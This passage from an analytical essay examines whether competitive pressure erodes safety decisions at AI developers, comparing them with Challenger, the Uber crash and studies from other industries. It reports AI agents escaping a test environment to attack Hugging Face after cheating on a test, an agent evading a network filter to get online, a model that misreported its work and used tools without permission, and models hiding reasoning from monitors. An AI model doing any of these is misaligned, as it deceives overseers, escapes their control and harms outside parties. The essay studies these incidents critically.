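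The NTSB's account supports only part of this. The sensors did pick up the woman early, but the software did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the braking it was allowed to use. The worry about false alarms roughly matches the fear of an "overly sensitive" brake. But the NTSB says the Volvo brake was disabled because of a technical conflict. Neither its findings nor its statement of probable cause mentions competitors, the chief executive or anyone's career.

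The claims about pressure may still be true. The NTSB does not assign blame, and engineers who fear for their jobs are unlikely to say so in a design document. But the claims need other evidence, and the crash is a weaker example of market pressure than it first appeared. The clearest sign of a safety-performance tradeoff in the NTSB's account is the removal of the second operator, because Uber itself cited an increase in test cars as a reason.

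Uber's later changes suggest that the technical obstacles were real but manageable. Within nine months of the crash, its engineers moved their radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority. Uber also ended the one-second hold and put a second person back in every car. It reported no increase in false alarms, though it was testing at up to 25 miles an hour instead of 45. Before the crash, the company apparently had too little reason to spend time on these problems.

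A different operator might have prevented the accident, since the NTSB calculated that an attentive one would have had two to four seconds to respond. But the NTSB also pointed out that people are very poor at watching for failures in an automated system, especially one that rarely fails. Replacing the operator would have reduced the risk, but by less than one might expect.

### Who can stop an AI release

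AI developers have even less experience to rely on than NASA or Uber had. Every new AI model differs from the last, whereas the shuttle flew with much the same joints each time. A series of AI releases without a disaster is therefore weaker evidence that the next one will be safe than a series of shuttle flights without a disaster was.

The authority to stop a release usually lies near the top of the company. Under OpenAI's safety framework as it stood in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appointed, made the decision and could do so without waiting for the group. A board committee set up in May 2024 could reverse it. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* argues that such formal structures became more important, but also more opaque, as most safety-focused leaders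 left or moved to other jobs.

This arrangement gives the decision to the person who deals most directly with investors and large customers. Advisers may feel less pressure from them, but don't make the decision. Even people with the formal power to say no may not use it. Thiokol could have stopped the Challenger launch and at first recommended waiting, but its managers gave way the same evening.

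Control over the timetable may matter as much as the right to refuse. Suppose a company expects to finish training a model on 1 March and announces its release for 1 April, which leaves 31 days for tests. If training takes two weeks longer than planned and the release date stays fixed, the testers have 17 days. Nobody has ordered them to test less, and the people who delayed the training may have had good reasons.

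Suppose a test in the last week before release gives an ambiguous warning, and the testers need ten more days to find out what it means. They get the ten days if the model can be released only after they declare it safe, but not if it will be released unless they show it is dangerous, because they can't show that in time. Safety frameworks have generally covered which tests a model needs in more detail than who sets the deadline for them, so outsiders can rarely tell which rule applies in practice.

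### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board while trying to cheat on a test, and about 700 took part in the attack. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, and that the company missed several chances to discover what was happening.

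An investigator following Rasmussen would want to know who received the warning in May, what else they had to finish that week, and what they would have lost by stopping the tests. The best-known outside investigation focused instead on how the models had behaved. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) in August. According to its opening statement, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The NTSB, by comparison, had 20 months for the Uber crash and examined the company's staffing, training and management as well as its software.

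METR has also called on AI companies to investigate the root causes of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask what "motives" lay behind a model's misbehaviour and how they arose from the conditions of training and deployment. Those conditions could include a rushed schedule, but investigators would start with the model and might never examine the managers' role.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's own technical report contained little reflection on decision-making and safety culture. According to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar, OpenAI's answers to Congress revealed significant security errors, including failures to isolate the agents properly. None of this establishes that haste or competition led OpenAI to make those errors or miss the warning in May.

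How much the investigators could see is also disputed. In September, a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) said that OpenAI may have limited the independent audit. METR's statement says that OpenAI removed no information important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Both could be true, because a company can restrict what investigators examine and then remove little from their report.

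### What happens to dissent

People who object to a decision can suffer for it even when they turn out to be right. After McDonald told the commission about the teleconference, Thiokol demoted him. The company reversed the demotion under pressure from Congress, and he later led the redesign of the joints.

Most companies have quieter ways to weaken dissent. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at technology companies in which executives support a safety team for a while, then gradually cut its funding as commercial interests take priority. When employees complain in public, the company dissolves the team and says its work is everyone's responsibility. The result resembles Uber's arrangement before the crash, when nobody's only job was safety.

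Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had become a lower priority than products. The following month, a group of current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has linked his dismissal to a memo he wrote about security. Mowshowitz, who summarises this account in *OpenAI #8*, cautions that it is only Aschenbrenner's side.

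In October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no further details.

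Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR about the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

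The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, but it can also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of critics. To judge this case, an outsider would need to see the rule, the messages and how OpenAI treated similar breaches by staff who had not raised safety concerns.

In either case, the dismissals could discourage other employees from raising concerns, because they know little more than the public does about what was allowed. The researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the firings had already made people less willing to disagree openly. Suppose five engineers notice a problem, and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 97%. If fear lowers each engineer's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report falls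 to 41%. Someone must also act on the report. Engineers advised against launching Challenger, but managers overruled them.

Staff take much less risk in objecting to pressure on the whole industry, which their employer may also oppose, than in telling a manager that next week's release should wait. In 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter saying that society may need the option to buy time, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure". Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

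## What AI developers have done under pressure

AI developers seldom say that a rival or an investor pushed them into a decision, so the strength of the evidence for pressure varies from case to case. It is strongest when a company documents the pressure itself, for instance by mentioning its rivals in its safety rules. In other cases the evidence comes from insiders, who usually speak anonymously and may know only part of what happened. Sometimes outsiders can only infer pressure from the fact that the company had competitors and was in a hurry.

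### Time for testing

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that the staff who tested for catastrophic risks had to finish within a week. One insider said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the testing time was nine days and that executives wanted to launch ahead of Google.

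OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. According to the *Journal*'s sources, further analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o was more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In the evaluation it published in August, OpenAI rated this risk as medium, and its rules permitted release at that level. If the sources are right, OpenAI had to revise the result of its hurried tests after the launch, although the revised result would not have prevented release.

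The *Financial Times* reported similar time pressure at OpenAI in April 2025, citing eight people who knew how the company tested its models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, released in April 2025. The sources blamed competition, and one tester said the company had been more thorough when the technology mattered less. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and its head of safety systems said it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

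Automation can do a month of routine tests in a few days. It helps less when each step depends on the one before, as when testers retrain a model to bring out a hidden ability, see where it fails and try again. If each round takes four days, a tester can finish 15 rounds in two months but only one in a week. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work.

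The claim that competition shortened the tests of GPT-4o and o3 relies on insiders' accounts. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the influence of competition is only an inference. Google released an experimental version in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, while Google said it was keeping its commitments. The company may have been rushing to keep up with OpenAI, or it may have thought that an experimental release didn't need the documentation yet.

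Comparable figures for the models of 2026 are hard to find. Developers publish long accounts of their test results but rarely say when testing began and ended. Release dates are a poor substitute because a company can test several models at once. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, lists new Anthropic models in September, October and November, but a month between releases doesn't mean each model was tested for a month.

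### Promises that depend on rivals

A safety framework matters most when following it requires sacrifices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their frameworks that their own actions may depend on what other developers do.

| Framework | What triggers the exception | What the company may then do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, October 2024** | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
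| **Google DeepMind, February 2025** | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Not adopt its own protocols | None in the clause |
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival |
| **Anthropic, February 2026** | Anthropic has no significant lead | Carry on where the old policy required a pause | Match or surpass rivals' safety efforts and publish regular risk reports |

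OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both acknowledged in writing that they face pressure. OpenAI wrote that it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so the OpenAI wording quoted here may since have changed.

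OpenAI's reason is that a rival's careless release would raise the risk to the world, so OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent less of it. That is true of any one company, but small increases add up. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of a major attack from 1% to 5%, and four other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding half a percentage point. Each can say it hardly changed the risk, but together they raise it to 7%.

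Requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival is better than having no such requirement, but it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful developer. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 out of 100 and the rival's scored 20, OpenAI could lower its own to 21 and still meet the requirement. OpenAI would also have to judge for itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI is not publicly known to have used the clause.

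Anthropic has broadened the exceptions in its safety policy over time. In the first version, in 2023, it promised to pause training if it could not make its models safe enough. It expected to loosen this commitment substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe. By October 2024, the existence of a rival without equivalent safeguards was enough to justify loosening it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause but kept a narrower promise to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it has a significant lead and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

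That duty ends when the lead runs out, so a two-month lead means a delay of at most two months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, waiting also does the most good when the leading developer does it. But it is hard to determine who is leading when every company keeps its best models private. If two developers each believed they were level, both would be free to continue.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to commit unilaterally "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also argued that the political climate had turned against regulation and that it could not meet the strictest requirements without coordination across the industry. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up. Fixed thresholds had been meant to set off an alarm, and Painter worried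 about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment triggers one.

Anthropic published the revision on 24 February, the same day Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. The two events are probably unrelated, because the scaling policy doesn't govern what the military may do with Claude.

A developer that can rewrite its framework has little need for an exception clause. Anthropic changed its policy, which required no finding about any particular rival, instead of invoking its 2024 clause and announcing that a rival had crossed a threshold. Much now depends on the quality of its risk reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covers AI doing AI research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR thought the report relied too heavily on a survey of Anthropic's staff,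 given the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

### Pauses and a shelved model at OpenAI

OpenAI interrupted its frontier training twice in the late summer of 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the first interruption came in August, after an unreleased model had escaped from its test environment. OpenAI also moved resources to safety work.

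IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes what led to the second pause. On 20 September, an agent was practising web searches in a training run. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that controls which site names a computer can look up, and reached a public chatbot through it. OpenAI admitted that its safety argument had relied on the assumptions that the model could not get online and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools.

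OpenAI dates the end of the pause to 1 October, so it lasted at most 12 days. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported the company's announcement on 23 October that training and internal use had resumed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

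Twelve days is a real loss for a company in a race, but each pause followed a safeguard failure that OpenAI then had to explain in public, and such incidents create pressure towards caution. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentions employee resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers in the weeks before the second pause. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT subscription. Chips that are not training a model can serve customers, so OpenAI may have lost less than usual by pausing then. That is speculation, and nothing public suggests that the smaller loss was the motive.

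OpenAI's other decision that month went against a more definite commercial plan. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, when the launch was only days or weeks away. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explains that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks unaided but worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff calls the decision "a rare case" of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

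So researchers could still stop a launch at a very late stage, which Thiokol's engineers could not do. But the circumstances favoured a delay. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, points out that the announcement came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, while the industry was under new pressure to answer for misuse of its models. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product for business customers. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was reliable for customers but dangerous to everybody else.

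OpenAI also did not stay out of the market for long. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited perhaps a month longer for a new model than they otherwise would have.

On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it also proposed a change in the burden of proof. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Under this rule, a team that ran out of time to complete the documentation would have to wait, the opposite of what happened before the Challenger launch. But OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", and a company that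 sets its own standard of proof can lower it when a deadline approaches.

### Anthropic's delay and Moonshot's missing data

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November 2026 until at least January 2027. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said the company would use the time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rojas reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities and computing to safety and security, in addition to the dozens who moved earlier. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

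Unlike OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's delay did not follow an accident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. It also reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has promised its suppliers such large payments that each week of delay costs it money. This is the best documented case of a frontier developer acting against the pressure on it.

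Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some of the time lost to the delay, "but far from all". Rojas lists two other restrictions that Amodei disclosed. Anthropic held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse, and it limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests.

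Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The delay is meant to slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. If a new model arrived every 120 days, Anthropic's capability researchers would be without the newest one about 12% of the time.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of at least 60 days, which on the same assumption would mean half the time. The gap between 14 and 60 days may be the closest thing in the public record to a measurement of pressure, because it compares what he thinks every developer should do with what he is prepared to do alone. Competition may not explain all of the difference, since he also describes the 14 days as an experiment and a first step.

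Amodei concedes that a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition is "very real". He also sees a tension in his own strategy, because a leading company has more influence over how carefully others behave, but its lead speeds up the whole field. A company that holds this view has one safety argument for staying ahead and another for slowing down, and outsiders can't easily tell which one it acted on in a particular case.

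The Chinese developer Moonshot permanently gave up some performance by removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It published the weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can now train the model on the missing material. The pressure on Moonshot is only inferred from its market, where a lower score on any test may put off customers.

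### How fast Anthropic was moving

On 5 November, less than four weeks before Amodei announced the delay, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier. The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

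The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark tests into a single score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

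METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, AI would account for about seven of the nine extra points. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) doubts how far it carries over to more complex work.

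A company can speed up in this way without anyone deciding to be less careful, because better tools let the same researchers get more done, so METR's figures are not evidence of shortcuts. But at 1.9 times the old pace, six weeks of development brings as much progress as about 11 weeks did before, and testers who still have six weeks have to assess a bigger change in what the model can do.

Even if the delay had stopped all of Anthropic's progress for six weeks, the company would still achieve almost 1.7 years' worth of progress at the old rate by keeping up the new pace for the other 46 weeks of the year. If the true acceleration were a factor of 1.3, which METR said would not surprise it, the result would be 1.15 years' worth. The delay would cancel the acceleration only if the true figure were near the bottom of METR's range. The two reports don't contradict each other, since METR measured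 the year before the delay, but a reader who knew only about the delay would underestimate Anthropic's speed.

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in August about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

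*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just under two. The company thought the true figure was probably lower, but also found it plausible that the overall speedup had passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company had been.

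### What employees fear about unreleased models

Some people inside the companies think that caution may soon require much more than a few weeks' delay. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about internal debates at the two companies. They told her that unreleased models were far more powerful than those on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

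Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. If so, developers learn less from testing as the decisions that depend on it become more important.

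Employees with direct knowledge of the matter said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. The fear about profit concerns what executives might do, and the article doesn't report a case in which executives had already overruled employees' objections. Employees who talk to a journalist are also probably more worried than their colleagues, so the two dozen sources can show that there was a serious dispute, but not how many people were on each side.

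OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and pointed to the delay in pretraining.

One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with their help. That would protect the public from outsiders misusing the models, but Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and an unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Commercial pressure would also remain in another form, because a model that earns nothing from customers can still repay its cost by speeding up research. That gives the company a reason to use the model widely internally before it has finished testing it.

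### Which decisions become public

Counting the careful and careless decisions in this record would not establish which kind is more common, because both kinds can go unreported. A company that quietly extends a test or decides against training a model has nothing to announce, and its staff have nothing to leak. But a company also gains nothing by publicising a test it cut short, whereas publicising a delay helps it with regulators and recruits.

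Suppose developers took 20 shortcuts and made 20 careful decisions in a year. If outsiders heard about a quarter of the shortcuts and three-quarters of the careful decisions, they would count 5 shortcuts and 15 careful decisions. If those proportions were reversed, they would count 15 shortcuts and 5 careful decisions, even though the developers had behaved the same way.

Even a fully public decision doesn't show what the company would have done without rivals. Without them, Anthropic might have delayed its training for six months, which would make the six-week delay evidence of both caution and pressure. Or it might have needed most of the six weeks anyway to finish work on security. Anthropic had already mentioned in its prospectus that safeguards against model theft delayed frontier training by more than a month, which may be part of the same delay.

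Competition also limits what outside investigators can publish. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern for a company that fears a faster race, and the redactions also protect its commercial secrets. METR was able to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not describe. It also pointed out that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so METR is under some pressure too.

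METR was going to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capability research and safety research, which would have helped to show how the company balances speed and safety in practice. Computing power is scarce, so giving more of it to one kind of work leaves less for the other, whereas job titles and policy wording can change without that tradeoff. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR reached any conclusion about the split.

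## Measured effects of pressure in other industries

To measure the effects of pressure, researchers need cases where pressure changed while the people and the technology stayed much the same. There are few such cases in AI. Other industries have decades of records on accidents, injuries or faults, so economists can compare the same company, or even the same person, under more and less pressure. Most of these studies are not experiments, and the groups they compare may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

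### Deadlines at the drug regulator

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and in return has promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of whether the deadlines affected safety. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label.

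Carpenter and his colleagues first reported severe problems with 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others. The FDA then found errors in their data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted missing "four or five" black box warnings but said that the FDA's own records had errors too. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. This made the near-deadline drugs three times as likely as the others to have a severe problem, down from nearly five times.

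Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few missed warnings mattered. Based on a rough calculation from the corrected figures, the true difference could be anywhere between 2 and 18 percentage points.

The study's main problem is that reviewers take longer over difficult drugs, so risky ones would tend to end up near the deadline even if nobody hurried. A larger sample would not fix this. Carpenter and other colleagues returned to the question in 2012, and Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the new analysis left out obvious alternative explanations and still contained errors. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also responded to the 2008 study, so neither side is neutral.

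The deadlines may have been worth having even if they let some unsafe drugs through. Tomas Philipson and other economists estimated in 2008 that patients had gained many more years of life from faster approval than they had lost to unsafe drugs.

### Races to publish first

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and most of the credit goes to whoever publishes a shape first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured both haste and the quality of the results in this field, which makes it the closest match to a race between AI developers. Scientists deposit each shape in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well the shape fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into a quality index for 20,434 proteins whose shapes were new to the archive.

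They could not observe how much competition each scientist had feared, so they predicted how often other papers would cite each result, using only what was known about the protein beforehand. They assumed that more promising projects attract more rivals, and compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

In university and company laboratories, about 6% of unpromising projects ended in a race, and the rate for promising projects was nearly four percentage points higher. Scientists finished the promising projects about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, a drop that would move an average structure down to about the 24th percentile.

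The difficulty of working on promising proteins seems to explain little of the drop in quality. The drop shrank by only about a tenth when Hill and Stein allowed for the size of the protein, the best available sign of difficulty. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, which set out to map as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for other laboratories. These groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on unpromising ones, and the quality of their structures fell much less than at other laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two declines, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition.

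One of their comparisons is close to the replacement test, but it keeps the person and changes the situation. When they compared each lead scientist's projects only with that scientist's other projects, the drop in quality shrank from 0.67 to 0.49 standard deviations. About a quarter of the gap may come from differences between the scientists who choose competitive projects and those who don't. The rest remains when the same person does both kinds of work, which fits the weak version of the claim about pressure better than the strong one.

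Hill and Stein's results are much less clear for actual races. Scientists in those races finished about five months sooner than those on other projects, but the quality of their work was almost the same. Hill and Stein reply that actual races are a poor measure of pressure, because people hurry when they fear rivals, whether or not those rivals exist. That is reasonable, but the finding on quality then depends on indirect measures of competition.

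Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists, who imagined a project with promising early results. They told a randomly chosen group that a rival team was very probably doing the same work and told the rest that this was very unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months instead of 17. Their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower, though the drop was 5% to 10% for the most substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment. Quality may suffer more in real projects, since scientists like to appear careful in surveys and only about a tenth of those contacted completed this one. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers found similar responses in most of the other fields it covered.

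Scientists who lose a race to publish a result first still get most of the reward. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish. A contest can therefore make people hurry even when it is far from winner-take-all.

Mistakes in this field can also be fixed. Later teams usually produced better versions of the rushed structures, typically for $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, which is wasteful but not disastrous.

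### Low profits and heavy debt

An airline that is short of money may put off maintenance or hire less experienced crews. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was about 7% lower. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

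In this basic comparison, the margin of error included zero. The effect was larger and more certain when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. Some airlines might have managers who are good at both making money and preventing accidents, so profits and safety could go together without one affecting the other. Comparing an airline with itself removes lasting differences of that kind, but not the effect of a new manager who improves or worsens both.

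The effect was strongest for smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect for the largest. She suggests that lack of money may restrict the largest airlines less, or that the government may inspect them more strictly. If stricter inspection is the reason, it prevented financial pressure from making passengers less safe.

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) examined injuries at 25,380 American workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by about 22% of its assets, injuries per hour worked at its sites were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries that kept people off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. Debt in later years did not predict injuries, so it is less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

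Cohn and Wardlaw then looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety.

- In 2004 a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply.
- In 2007 and 2008 the financial crisis hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due at the time.
- During the 2000s changes in the oil price gave oil producers more or less cash to spend at their other businesses.

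Together, these events suggest that injury rates fall by about 8% to 12% when a company's cash flow rises by one standard deviation. Each comparison has its own weakness. The oil comparison, for instance, covers only 150 workplaces at 19 companies. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that one hidden factor is unlikely to explain all three results, though they don't claim proof.

Lenders can also put direct pressure on a company when it breaks a condition of a loan, because the breach gives them influence over how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that the pressure to cut costs after such a breach makes workplaces less safe.

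### Targets that are almost within reach

Financial analysts publish forecasts of companies' profits, and a company's share price can fall sharply if it misses its forecast by even a cent. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) used data on 868 companies from 2002 to 2011 to compare those that met or just beat these forecasts with those that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one worker in 24 was injured in the first group and one in 27 in the second, a difference of roughly 12%, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*.

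Among companies that ended up near their forecast, injuries were higher where employees produced more and where the company had cut spending it could postpone, which may include training and supervision. But Caskey and Ozel could see only which companies ended up near their forecast, not which had struggled to reach it. A company that cut corners and still missed its forecast counts in the comparison group, which would make the effect look too small. Companies whose managers always chase targets may also be careless in other ways, which would make the effect look too large.

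*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel's summary of their study, lists three conditions that weakened the link between earnings pressure and workplace injuries: strong unions, state laws that made injuries more expensive for employers, and large government contracts, which a company with a poor safety record can lose. Managers at these companies also had targets to meet, but injuries cost the companies more.

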